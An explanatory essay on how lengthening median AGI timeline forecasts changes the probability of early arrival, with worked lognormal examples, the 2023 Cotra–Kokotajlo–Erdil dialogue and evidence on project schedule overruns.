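# How longer median AGI timelines affect the chance of early arrival and the planning of AI safety

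## What does an AGI timeline forecast say, and why would someone lengthen it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows whether or when anyone will build it, and the people who have studied the question longest disagree by decades. Companies, governments and safety researchers still need to estimate the date, because a law or safety technique that takes six years to prepare is of little use if AGI arrives in four.

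AGI forecasts usually reach the public as a single year. That year normally comes from a timeline distribution, which gives the forecaster's probability for each possible arrival date. Some forecasters think these distributions place AGI too early, because people underestimate how long projects take, and that the probability should stretch towards later dates. Here is an invented example of a distribution, counting years from today.

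| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3% | 3% |
| Year 2 | 7% | 10% |
| Year 3 | 10% | 20% |
| Year 4 | 9% | 29% |
| Year 5 | 8% | 37% |
| Year 6 | 7% | 44% |
| Year 7 | 6% | 50% |
| Years 8–20 | 25% | 75% |
| Years 21–50 | 15% | 90% |
| After year 50, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely arrival year. For this forecaster it is year 3, though she gives that year only a 10% chance. The median is the date by which she gives a 50% chance of arrival, which is the end of year 7. Other percentiles are the dates by which she gives other chances of arrival. Her 10th percentile is the end of year 2, and her 90th is the end of year 50. The right tail is the probability spread thinly over dates decades away, and it is why her median comes four years after her mode. Her early-arrival probability is the chance she gives to arrival within a stated short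 period. For a period of three years, it is 20%.

This forecaster's median is seven years, but she gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives within three years and a 25% chance that it takes more than twenty. Someone who hears only "seven years" will probably picture a much narrower range, such as six to eight.

Real forecasts also have this lopsided shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord takes figures from a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to sometime after 2050. Ord rightly calls "4 years" a terrible summary of a view like that.

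Mixing up the mode and the median can also make a forecast appear to move when it hasn't. Early in 2026 several newspapers reported on how far the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others had compared an old mode with new medians. Do that to the invented forecaster above and she seems to have added four years to her timeline without changing her mind about anything. (The AI Futures Project, which is Kokotajlo's own group, accepted some of the blame, since it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.)

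### Forecasts of different things

A median is also meaningless unless the milestone is specified. Three milestones are common in forecasts. An automated coder is an AI that can take over all the programming work at an AI company. AGI, as defined above, is broader. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, whatever its design. The gap between one person's median for an automated coder and another person's median for transformative AI doesn't measure how much they disagree, because the medians are for different milestones.

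Kokotajlo's median of 2030, for instance, is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. Part of the eight-year gap comes from different views of how fast AI is moving, and part from the choice of milestone. We can't work out the size of each part from the two medians alone.

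Forecasters also disagree about the gap between milestones, so adding a standard allowance for it would not fix this problem. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but expert-level AI later. Which of them has "shorter timelines" therefore depends on the milestone.

Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow development down could accept every number in it and still have a later median.

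### The case for a later date

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The usual explanation is that planners add up the time they expect each step to take and leave no time for steps they forgot or that go wrong. Outside observers tend to overestimate instead. The same year, Douglas Hofstadter jokingly proposed Hofstadter's law in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. It holds that a thing always takes longer than you expect, even after you have allowed for Hofstadter's law. He was writing about how long computers were taking to beat the best human chess players, who still won even though the computers searched more deeply.

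Taken literally, the law is useless to a forecaster because it implies that no allowance for delay is ever enough. To use it, a forecaster has to choose a schedule correction, which is a definite change to the timeline distribution meant to offset the planning fallacy. Forecasters might be able to set the size of the correction from records of how late past projects ran, if building AGI is enough like those projects. But they first have to decide what form the correction should take, which three forecasters argued about in November 2023.

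### The 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines* (2023) is a three-hour written conversation between Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Oliver Habryka moderated. All three forecast the year when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023, which avoids most of the problem of forecasters using different milestones.

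Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a later conversation, Erdil recalled that each median differed from the next by a factor of three. That is about right, so the three forecasts are roughly evenly spaced as ratios, although Cotra's median is only 9 years later than Kokotajlo's and 27 years earlier than Erdil's.

Cotra raised Hofstadter's law first, although Habryka's summary credits Erdil. She told Kokotajlo that his scenario made sense and that she put a lot of weight on it, but that there were other scenarios and his "whole timetable leaves little room for Hofstadter's law". Erdil replied that he would say the same about Cotra's timetable.

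She pointed to two weaknesses in the language models of 2023. They were poor at learning a new skill from a few examples, and they behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. She didn't think either weakness would prevent AGI, but she thought fixing each would take bigger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo was allowing for. She compared the situation with driverless cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough except in rare cases, but then took years more work. The AI products she had expected in 2021 also didn't arrive until 2023.

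Kokotajlo granted part of this. He said he had fallen for the planning fallacy by assuming that some company would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI, when in practice companies were slower and clumsier. But he disputed the size of the correction. He thought the other two were treating the law as a multiplier on the whole timeline, whereas he took it to mean something like "add three years". Erdil agreed that he was using a multiplier. He would do the same for any forecast, not only for AGI, and he thought adding a fixed number of years was a bad method unless one had a strong reason specific to the field.

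The two rules give similar results for short forecasts but very different ones for long forecasts. Doubling an estimate of four years gives eight, and adding three years gives seven. For an estimate of forty years, the results are eighty and forty-three.

Kokotajlo's reason was that the planning fallacy affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not forecasts made by extending a trend. For example, nobody projecting Moore's law (the decades-long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip) halves the slope from today onwards to allow for things taking longer than expected.

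That seems correct, because the slope of a long trend already includes delays. Chipmakers hit snags throughout the decades that produced the graph, so a forecaster who halves the slope to allow for future snags counts them twice.

Only part of an AGI forecast is a trend. Cotra and colleagues mostly reasoned from a model of how much computing power AGI would need and when developers will have it, with better algorithms counted as a reduction in the amount needed. Growth in computing power is a trend, but no trend shows how much would be enough to replace 99% of remote workers, or how much engineering would be needed as well. Forecasters have to judge those amounts, which looks a lot like imagining steps.

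Kokotajlo thought short scenarios were more exposed to the planning fallacy than long ones, and he said he had corrected for it in the short ones. He could quite easily see AGI happening in 2025, but because things take longer than he expects, he doubled the wait and got 2027. He was open to moving his median a few years later, but he thought adding fifteen years on these grounds was very implausible.

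Everyone in the conversation accepted some correction to the forecast, but they disagreed about which parts it should apply to and whether Kokotajlo had already made it.

Erdil's forty years came mainly from doubt about models based on computing power, rather than from Hofstadter's law. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years on, he would judge that a model of the kind the others used had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of such a model, he said, he would roughly agree with Cotra. He gave the other 50% to the models having missed something important. In that case he saw no clear path to AGI, so he defaulted to the long timescales that suit a technology nobody has a plan for. As a result, he gave a one in three chance of a wait longer than 75 years and a one in five chance of more than 175. Kokotajlo asked him why it should take thirty years after 2030, rather than three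 hundred or three. Erdil replied that he was essentially stating the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition.

Forecasters can lengthen a timeline by stretching the whole schedule or by allowing for the chance that their model is wrong. If they double every date, the early dates move back along with the late ones. If they instead say "there's a 50% chance that my model is wrong, and then it takes much longer", they keep the model's early dates but halve their probability. The two methods can produce the same median but quite different chances that AGI arrives in the next three years.

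Cotra also argued for correcting short forecasts in particular. If the question is whether something will take four years or more than four, doubt about almost any detail makes "more than four" more likely, because there is so little room for it to shorten the time. Erdil asked why the same wouldn't be true of twenty years. Cotra didn't think it would be insane to say so, but she pointed out that there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes over twenty years than over four.

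A commenter on the dialogue distinguished the planning fallacy from unknown obstacles, which the participants had not clearly separated. The planning fallacy is a claim about bias in one direction, so correcting for it makes a timeline longer. Unknown obstacles are different because there are also unknown accelerants, and being unsure about both is a reason to put more probability on early dates as well as late ones. The commenter thought that many people added probability only to the late dates, and that this was a huge mistake. Someone who lengthens a timeline "to be humble" should say whether they are correcting for bias or are unsure.

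Some of these forecasts are now out of date. Erdil's median scenario had individual AI companies earning around $30 billion a year after ten years. Revenue grew so much faster than he expected that he later shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30, and Forethought cites his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. Kokotajlo has moved to somewhat later dates. The argument about the correction doesn't depend on either man's current forecast, and the participants had not resolved it when the conversation ended.

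Towards the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2026 and asked for everyone's probability of "AGI by 2027", before any of the scenario had come true. He said 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%, though they had not defined "AGI" here as carefully as they had the remote jobs. Cotra's median wait was more than three times Kokotajlo's, but she still gave a 20% chance to a date about four years away. Erdil's median was in the 2060s, and he still gave that date a small chance.

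These answers come from three people with three models, so they don't show how one person's forecast would change if she accepted the correction. How would accepting it change the probability she assigns to AGI arriving early, and which of her plans should change?

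## How much early probability remains when the median moves later?

All of the early probability could remain when the median moves later, or none of it. To see why, write F(t) for the probability that AGI arrives within t years. F(t) never falls as t grows, because a forecaster who gives 10% to arrival within two years must give at least 10% to arrival within three. The median, m, is the number of years for which F(m) = 1/2.

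The chance that AGI arrives by any given date before the median is between 0 and 50%, and the median alone doesn't narrow that range. One forecaster might have a median of eight years because she is sure that AGI will take between seven and nine. Another might give 49% to the coming year, 1% to the seven years after it, and 50% to everything later. Both medians are eight years, but the first forecaster gives no chance of arrival within three years and the second gives at least 49%.

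When the median moves from five years to eight, the chance of arrival within six years goes from at least 50% to at most 50%, and the same is true for any date between the two medians. But the chance of arrival within three years is below 50% both before and after the move, so it may have fallen, stayed the same or even risen.

The five corrected forecasts below all have a median of eight years, but only one of them would justify ignoring the chance of AGI in the next three years.

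### An invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster's median wait for AGI is five years and her forecast is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. She gives a 19% chance that AGI takes less than half her median, or 2.5 years, and the same chance that it takes more than twice her median, or 10 years. A lognormal distribution rules out negative waits and has a long right tail, so it suits the lopsided forecasts that people give.

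Two numbers define a lognormal. One is the median, and the other is the log standard deviation, which sets how wide the ratios are. Hers is 0.8, so about two-thirds of her probability lies within a factor of 2.2 of the median, between 2.2 and 11 years. Her 10th percentile is 1.8 years and her 90th is 13.9. Her chance of arrival within t years is

F(t) = Φ( ln(t/5) / 0.8 )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For three years the bracket comes to −0.64, and 26% of the curve lies below that. Her early-arrival probability is therefore 26%. (All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published this forecast.)

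Some published forecasts use lognormals. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used them for several parts of an estimate of when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding the best engineer at an AGI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. For each of these parts, they gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. The median was the geometric mean of the range's two ends (the square root of their product). For example, Lifland allowed 1 to 30 months for obstacles he hadn't thought of, which gives a median of √30, or about 5.5 months.

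### How much probability has to move

Now suppose the invented forecaster moves her median later, to eight years. She had given arrival within eight years a probability of F(8) = 72%, and she must now give it 50%, so 22 percentage points must move from the first eight years to later dates. In general, moving the median from m to a later date m′ shifts a net probability of F(m′) − 1/2 from before m′ to after it.

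She has to move 22 points past year 8, but she can choose which earlier dates to take them from. Of her original 72%, 26 points fell in the first three years and 46 fell between year 3 and year 8. If she took all 22 points from the later period, her early-arrival probability would stay at 26%. If she took them all from the first three years, it would fall to 4%. Taking the same share from every date before year 8 would leave 18%. She could also get below 4% by moving more probability from the first three years into the next five, which wouldn't change the total before year 8.

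Lengthening only the right tail of a forecast doesn't move the median. Suppose a forecaster has a median of five years and a 90th percentile of 14, and she then doubles the part of each wait that lies beyond year five. Her 90th percentile rises to 23 years, but her median stays at five because the first five years still hold 50% of the probability. Someone who says "I've put more weight on AGI taking decades" might have made only this change.

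### Five ways to reach eight years

Each correction in this table moves her median from five years to eight.

| Correction | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (median still 5 years) | 26% | 50% | 14 years |
| Add 3 years to every date | 0% | 13% | 17 years |
| Multiply every date by 1.6 | 11% | 28% | 22 years |
| Multiply by an uncertain factor with median 1.6 | 16% | 32% | 29 years |
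| Give 37% to a slower scenario | 17% | 33% | 34 years |
| Stretch only the time beyond year 3, by 2.5 | 26% | 37% | 30 years |

Each row corresponds to a different belief about what causes delay, and a forecaster who uses a row should at least hold that belief. The rows don't show whether the record of late projects supports any of these beliefs.

**Adding three years** makes sense if some missing step will take three years however easy everything else turns out to be, which is an extreme thing to be sure of. Her early-arrival probability then drops to zero, because even with a breakthrough tomorrow, AGI couldn't arrive until that step was finished. Taken literally, Kokotajlo's "add three years" would have removed all of the early probability he cared about most, though he presumably didn't mean it that strictly.

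An added delay can also be uncertain. Lifland and Jurkovic added one for unforeseen obstacles and gave it a wide range. Lifland's estimate ran from 1 to 30 months, while professional forecasters from the group FutureSearch gave a median of 14.7 months and a range of 2 to 59 (all in months of progress at the 2024 pace). Uncertainty about the delay restores some of the early probability that a fixed delay removes. If our forecaster thinks the missing step is equally likely to take one year or 4.4 years, her median is still eight years, but her chance of arrival within three years is 6%.

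**Multiplying every date** by the same factor is the right correction if all the work goes slower than planned in the same proportion. With a factor of 1.6, arrival within three years corresponds to arrival within 1.9 years on the original schedule, which she gave only an 11% chance.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an example with nearly the same factor. *AI 2027* described a takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, that lasted through 2027. Early in 2026 the group estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, everything takes 1.54 times as long. Stretching the timeline by that factor from April 2025, when the scenario came out, moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029, the dates the group gives. The start moves by about a year and the end by about a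 year and a half.

Multiplication reduces the probability of arrival by the largest proportion for the earliest dates. It cuts the forecaster's chance of arrival within three years by a little over half, and her chance within two years by about two-thirds, from 13% to 4%.

**Multiplying by an uncertain factor** suits someone who expects delay but doesn't know how much, which seems to describe anyone in this field. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Its headline estimates earlier that year were between 58% and 66%. The same group's estimates for the same scenario therefore implied factors from 1.1 to 1.7 within a year.

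In the example, the factor is itself lognormal, with median 1.6 and log standard deviation 0.6, which makes it much more uncertain than the range above. It has an 80% chance of falling between 0.74 and 3.5, and a 22% chance of being below one, in which case AGI arrives sooner than she first thought. Her median is later, but she has still allowed for accelerants. Her early-arrival probability is 16%, compared with 11% for the fixed factor.

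If the factor is independent of the original wait, the new log standard deviation is the square root of 0.8² + 0.6², which is 1.0. Then ln(3/8)/1.0 is −0.98, and 16% of the bell curve lies below that.

But independence may be a bad assumption. Perhaps the overruns are worst in the cases where AGI was a long way off anyway. If the overrun and the original time to AGI are perfectly correlated, their log standard deviations add up to 1.4, and the chance of arrival within three years is 24%. She keeps nearly all of her early probability, even though her median and typical overrun are the same as in the independent case.

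**Giving weight to a slower scenario** expresses doubt about the forecast as a whole. The forecaster thinks there is a 63% chance that her original view was right and a 37% chance that she has missed something big. If she has missed something, the wait is lognormal with a median of 20 years and the same spread as before. Erdil had this kind of doubt about models based on computing power. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project and FutureSearch both put significant probability on some other factor greatly slowing the arrival of superhuman coders.

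The slower scenario gives less than a 1% chance of arrival within three years, so almost all of the early-arrival probability comes from the original forecast, and it is 63% of what it was before. The same holds for any date in the near future. For example, her chance of arrival within two years falls from 13% to 8%, which is twice the chance that remains under multiplication.

Halstead made roughly this kind of adjustment in August 2026. With his settings, the AI Futures Project model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Assigning a one-in-eight chance to the automated coder taking far longer would produce about the same numbers, though he doesn't describe his adjustment that way.

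### Where the stretch begins

The last row of the table leaves the first three years unchanged and slows down everything after them. An arrival that she expected at year 5, two years after the slowdown begins, now comes at year 8, five years after it begins. Her early-arrival probability stays at 26%, even though her median moves as much as in every other row.

The result depends heavily on the choice to start the stretch at year 3. If the stretch begins at year s, the factor needed to move the median from m to m′ is (m′ − s)/(m − s).

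| Stretch begins | Factor needed | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.6 | 11% |
| After 1 year | 1.75 | 14% |
| After 2 years | 2 | 19% |
| After 3 years | 2.5 | 26% |
| After 4 years | 4 | 26% |
| After 5 years | No factor is enough | 26% |

The later the stretch begins, the larger it has to be. If it begins after three years, the chance of arrival in her forecast drops from 14% during the third year to only 5% during the fourth. She needs some reason to expect progress to slow down at about that time.

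In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030. Companies have been increasing the computing power used to train their leading models more than fourfold each year. He argues that they can't keep this up beyond 2030, because they would run short of chips and electricity and would need too large a share of the economy. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and he expects researchers to have used up the easy improvements. He sums up his view as "this decade or bust", though he immediately softens this to allow for AGI arriving later.

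Patel was describing the shape of his own whole forecast, but his argument also supports correcting other forecasts for the years after 2030. The end of 2030 is now about four years away, so a forecaster who agreed with him could lengthen her timeline considerably without lowering her chance of AGI in the next three years. This correction applies only if her original forecast left out the slowdown, because otherwise she would be counting it twice.

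A member of the AI Futures Project gave a related reason when a reader asked whether another year of data would make the group more certain. The member replied that the group might become less confident if timelines came to look longer, partly because computing power and human labour are projected to grow more slowly in later years. Each step towards AGI would therefore take longer in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

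The AI Futures Project's 2026 grading exercise also shows this effect. The group first scaled the dates to 65% of the scenario's pace, which put the takeoff at late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which delayed the start by roughly another half a year, to mid-2028, and the end by another full year, to mid-2030.

Forecasters also move late dates by more than early ones when they adjust a model's forecast by judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland pushed back his model's dates for the arrival of an automated coder, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His median went from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile went from 2062 to 2085. Counting from publication at the end of 2025, the median wait grew by about a third and the 90th-percentile wait by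 more than 60%. A single multiplier would have lengthened both waits by the same proportion, and a fixed delay would have added the same number of years to both.

### Wider is not the same as later

A lognormal forecast can become more uncertain without its median moving later, though people often talk as if the two were the same. Widening the spread around a fixed median makes both early and late arrival more likely. Suppose the invented forecaster keeps her median at five years but raises her log standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2. Her chance that AGI takes more than twenty years rises from 4% to 12%, and her chance that it arrives within three years rises from 26% to 34%.

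In December 2025, Kokotajlo deliberately increased the uncertainty on both sides of the new model's forecast but kept its median, so anyone who followed only the median would have missed the change. The model's dates were later than his intuition suggested, and he had some private information that pointed towards shorter timelines, but he also felt that he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant longer ones. The resulting forecast, published in the AI Futures Project post, gave about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

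The chance of early arrival can rise even when the median moves later, if the forecast's spread also increases enough. With a median of eight years and a log standard deviation of 1.54, the chance of arrival within three years is 26%, the same as in the original forecast. With a log standard deviation of 2, it is 31%, although the median is three years later than in the original.

A log standard deviation of 2 is very wide, but 0.8 is probably too narrow for this subject. Cotra's 2023 answers, a median of 13 years and a 20% chance within about four years, fit a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.4. Erdil's answers, a median of 40 years and a 6% chance within about four years, fit a lognormal with a log standard deviation of about 1.5. Both fits are rough because the four-year chances were for a looser milestone than the medians. Forethought notes that all three participants' curves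 had the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently".

The same multiplier removes a larger share of early probability from forecasters who were more confident about their median. If the invented forecaster had started with a log standard deviation of 1.4, her chance of arrival within three years would have been 36%. Multiplying every date by 1.6 would then have reduced it to 24%, a loss of a third. With the narrower spread, she lost more than half.

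Taking account of people who disagree can also widen a forecast. Ord suggests that mixing the three forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable approach. In an equal mixture, the chance of arrival by any date is the average of the separate chances, so Kokotajlo's 50%, Cotra's 20% and Erdil's 6% give about 25% for AGI by 2027. Adopting this mixture would have raised Cotra's estimate from 20% to about 25%, even though Erdil's median was far later than hers.

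A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay reported that, after taking other people's opinions into account, they had a somewhat wider distribution, with a longer median but also a higher probability on very short timelines.

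## Does the evidence on late projects justify lowering the chance of early arrival?

The evidence on late projects justifies lowering the chance of early arrival, but probably by less than half. Most large projects finish late and few finish early, so a forecaster who plans the way project managers do should move her dates later. But the typical delay is smaller than the delays in famous disasters, and some of its causes don't apply to AGI.

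The average delay can be a very misleading guide to the chance of early arrival. Suppose that four projects in five finished exactly on schedule and the fifth took ten times as long as planned. The average project would then take 2.8 times as long as planned. A one-in-five chance of a tenfold delay removes only a fifth of the invented forecaster's early probability, so her chance of AGI within three years should fall from 26% to 21%. Multiplying all her dates by 2.8 would wrongly reduce it to 3%.

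She needs to know how delays are distributed. If R is the ratio of actual to planned time, her corrected chance of arrival within t years is the average of F(t/R) over the possible values of R. If nearly every project runs late, R is nearly always above one, and her chance of arrival by any given date falls. If only a few projects run extremely late, her probability of very late arrival rises, but most of her early probability stays where it was.

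### Students and their theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their honours theses. Each student gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

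| Prediction | Average forecast | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, or 1.64 times the average best guess. This average understates the delay because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. More than half the students missed their own worst-case date.

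Many students finished within five or ten days of their best guess and some finished far later, but almost nobody finished much earlier. This is about the best evidence there is for moving every forecast date later. Still, four of the 37 students finished by the date they had predicted if everything went well, so the delays didn't eliminate early finishes.

The size of the delay varied with the task. In a second study, students took about 1.8 times as long as they predicted, both on schoolwork and on chores such as fixing a bicycle. In two more studies with short assignments, the ratio was only about 1.2, excluding students the researchers had prompted to think about their past. These results could be used to support any multiplier for AGI timelines from 1.2 to 1.8.

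Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish their work. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work ahead, 3% were about problems that might come up and 1% were about past problems. When Cotra and colleagues discussed their AGI forecasts in 2023, she worried that Kokotajlo was doing something similar, seeing how AGI could be built and concluding that it was only a few years away.

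The researchers removed the bias by asking some students to recall when they usually finished assignments, and then to describe how they might finish the new one at that usual time. These students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0 days, and 60% finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of students who got no such prompt. Their individual predictions still missed by about two days, as much as everyone else's, but they were now as likely to finish early as late. A good correction to an AGI forecast might likewise put the median in the right place without making early arrival any easier to rule out.

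### Over budget is not the same as late

Much of the best-known evidence on large projects is about cost. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the planned and actual costs of 1,471 IT projects, most of them run by American public agencies. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six was a "black swan" that went 200% over budget on average. Those projects overran their schedules by much less, almost 70%.

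The gap is even clearer in a later sample of 1,355 public-sector IT projects. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical project kept to its budget and took 24% longer than planned. The typical black swan, a project with an extreme cost overrun, went 130% over budget but took 41% longer than planned, which is only modestly later than an ordinary project.

A project can also come in under budget without finishing early. Half the public IT projects of the previous four years had suffered budget cuts, which averaged 75%. The pair's working paper, *Double Whammy* (2013), calls finishing far under budget "hardly an achievement" when someone has taken the budget away. (It also gives a schedule overrun of 55% for three projects out of four, so even one research group hasn't settled how late IT projects usually are.)

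The largest of these samples has 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses planned and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project came in on budget, and overruns and underruns were about equally common. But the average project cost 1.8 times its budget, because a few went far over. The worst was a small piece of workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

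They found that large cost overruns follow a power law with exponent α, meaning that the share of projects whose ratio of actual to planned cost exceeds x is proportional to x^−(α − 1). They estimated α at 2.3 for costs above twice the budget. So of the projects that exceed a given ratio in that range, about 41% also exceed double that ratio, and about 5% exceed ten times it.

The data include planned and actual durations for only 962 projects. Delays also fit a power law, but with an exponent of 3.3, so extreme delays are far rarer than extreme cost overruns. Of the projects that exceed a given ratio of actual to planned time, 20% exceed double that ratio and 0.5% exceed ten times it.

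The real record is probably worse, because the sample had no abandoned projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data. An abandoned project is rather like AGI taking decades longer or never arriving. Including one would move a little probability from every early date to very late arrival or none.

A forecaster who mistook these cost figures for delays would keep her median and only widen her forecast around it. Multiplying the invented forecaster's timeline by an uncertain factor with a median of one and a log standard deviation of 0.6 would raise the chance of arrival within three years from 26% to about 30%.

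Delays have to be measured separately, and the share of projects that run late varies widely by type. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, compared hydroelectric dams with other energy projects for a Canadian inquiry. They found that 93% of nuclear power projects ran late, as did 80% of dams, 64% of wind farms, 22% of solar plants, and 12% of electricity transmission projects.

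### Turning the record into a correction

Reference class forecasting is the standard way to apply such data to a new project. The planner works out how far similar past projects overran and uses that distribution to choose an uplift, which she adds to her estimate. The less risk of an overrun she is willing to accept, the larger the uplift.

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), which Oxford Global Projects prepared for a Swiss energy foundation, illustrates the steps with data from 200 past nuclear projects. Half of them overran their schedules by 40% or less, and 80% overran by 104% or less. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of running late should therefore add 40% to her schedule, and one who accepts only a 20% chance should add 104%. A ten-year plan becomes fourteen years in the first case and just over twenty in the second.

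Someone preparing for AGI worries about it coming early, so she should look at the small overruns rather than the large ones that concern a builder worried about finishing late. In the nuclear data, 10% of projects overran by 2% or less, and 20% overran by 20% or less. If AGI were a nuclear project with a ten-year schedule, there would be a 10% chance of finishing within about 10.2 years. It would therefore be reckless for her to plan for year fourteen or year twenty, even though that would be cautious for a builder.

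Applied properly, the method also makes a forecast less certain. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes it as moving the best guess towards the average of past projects and widening the forecast's range towards the range of their outcomes. A forecaster who moves the median later without widening the range has applied only half of the method.

The next table shows how the invented forecaster's chance of AGI within three years would change if she multiplied every date by the typical overrun in each record.

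| Record | Typical schedule overrun | Her chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plants | 0% (mean) | 26% |
| Public-sector IT projects | 24% (median) | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 27% (median) | 17% |
| Nuclear projects | 40% (median) | 14% |
| Honours theses | 64% (from the average times) | 10% |

Using the whole distribution for nuclear projects instead of its median gives a 13% chance of early arrival and moves her median from five years to nearly eight. So one of the worst records in construction supports roughly the same correction as in the last section, where she multiplied every date by 1.6 and kept an 11% chance. Even this may be too large a correction, because it treats each date in her forecast as a plan with no allowance for delay. If her right tail already includes such an allowance, she is counting the delay twice.

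### How much of the record applies to AGI?

Reference class forecasting assumes that a new project will do no better or worse than past ones, which can be reasonable for roads. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, removed one road project at a time from their data, calculated cost uplifts from the rest, and checked whether those uplifts would have covered the missing project. The uplift for a 50% risk covered 9 of 18 projects, and the uplift for a 20% risk covered 14, very close to the expected 50% and 80%. Nobody can run this check for AGI, because no AGI project has been finished.

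Some projects run late because their planners gave dates they didn't believe. The Muskrat Falls report attributes overruns to optimism and to political bias, which it treats as deliberate deception. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, on British transport projects, also lists strategic misrepresentation and economic incentives among the possible causes. An AI company raising money might have similar reasons to promise early dates, but an independent forecaster doesn't need anyone to approve her project, so she should correct only for honest optimism. The thesis students' predictions show that honest optimism can be large, but the researchers who studied them also found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. Most AGI forecasters are at least partly observers of the companies doing the work.

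AGI will also arrive when the first of several companies succeeds, whereas a dam depends on a single builder. Suppose three companies plan to finish on the same date, and their delays are independent and follow the same pattern as those of nuclear projects. The median delay for the first to finish would be about 20%, half the figure for a single project. Real companies would share many of their delays, such as a shortage of chips or an unsolved research problem, so having several companies would reduce the delay by less than this.

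Planned time may not be the right unit for measuring delays. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) argues that forecasters who pool different projects must first divide the delays by the right quantity, and its author knows of no argument that planned duration is the right one. The IT data conflict on a similar question, whether longer projects have larger cost overruns. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found no significant difference in cost overruns between short, medium and long projects, but in the 2012 sample each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. If delays also grow faster than the length of the plan, a forecaster should stretch her late dates by a larger factor than her early ones, so she will keep more of her early probability than the table suggests.

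### Blockers and accelerants

In the comments under the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo argued that a forecast should also widen towards early dates, to allow for unknown factors that could speed up progress. A reader replied that, in their experience of civil engineering and bringing consumer products to market, unknown factors had mostly been obstacles. But the reader granted that Moore's law and the efficiency of solar panels were different, because surprises there had been balanced or even favourable.

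Kokotajlo replied that construction and product launches are the very kinds of projects where people commit the planning fallacy. He thought the reader had noticed a bias in how people forecast them, rather than a fact about the world.

Those two explanations are hard to separate with overrun data, because a project can be late by the same ratio whether its plan was too hopeful or its surprises were unusually bad.

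For a forecaster, though, the distinction matters less than whether she made her forecast by imagining a series of steps, as the managers of late projects did, or by extending a trend.

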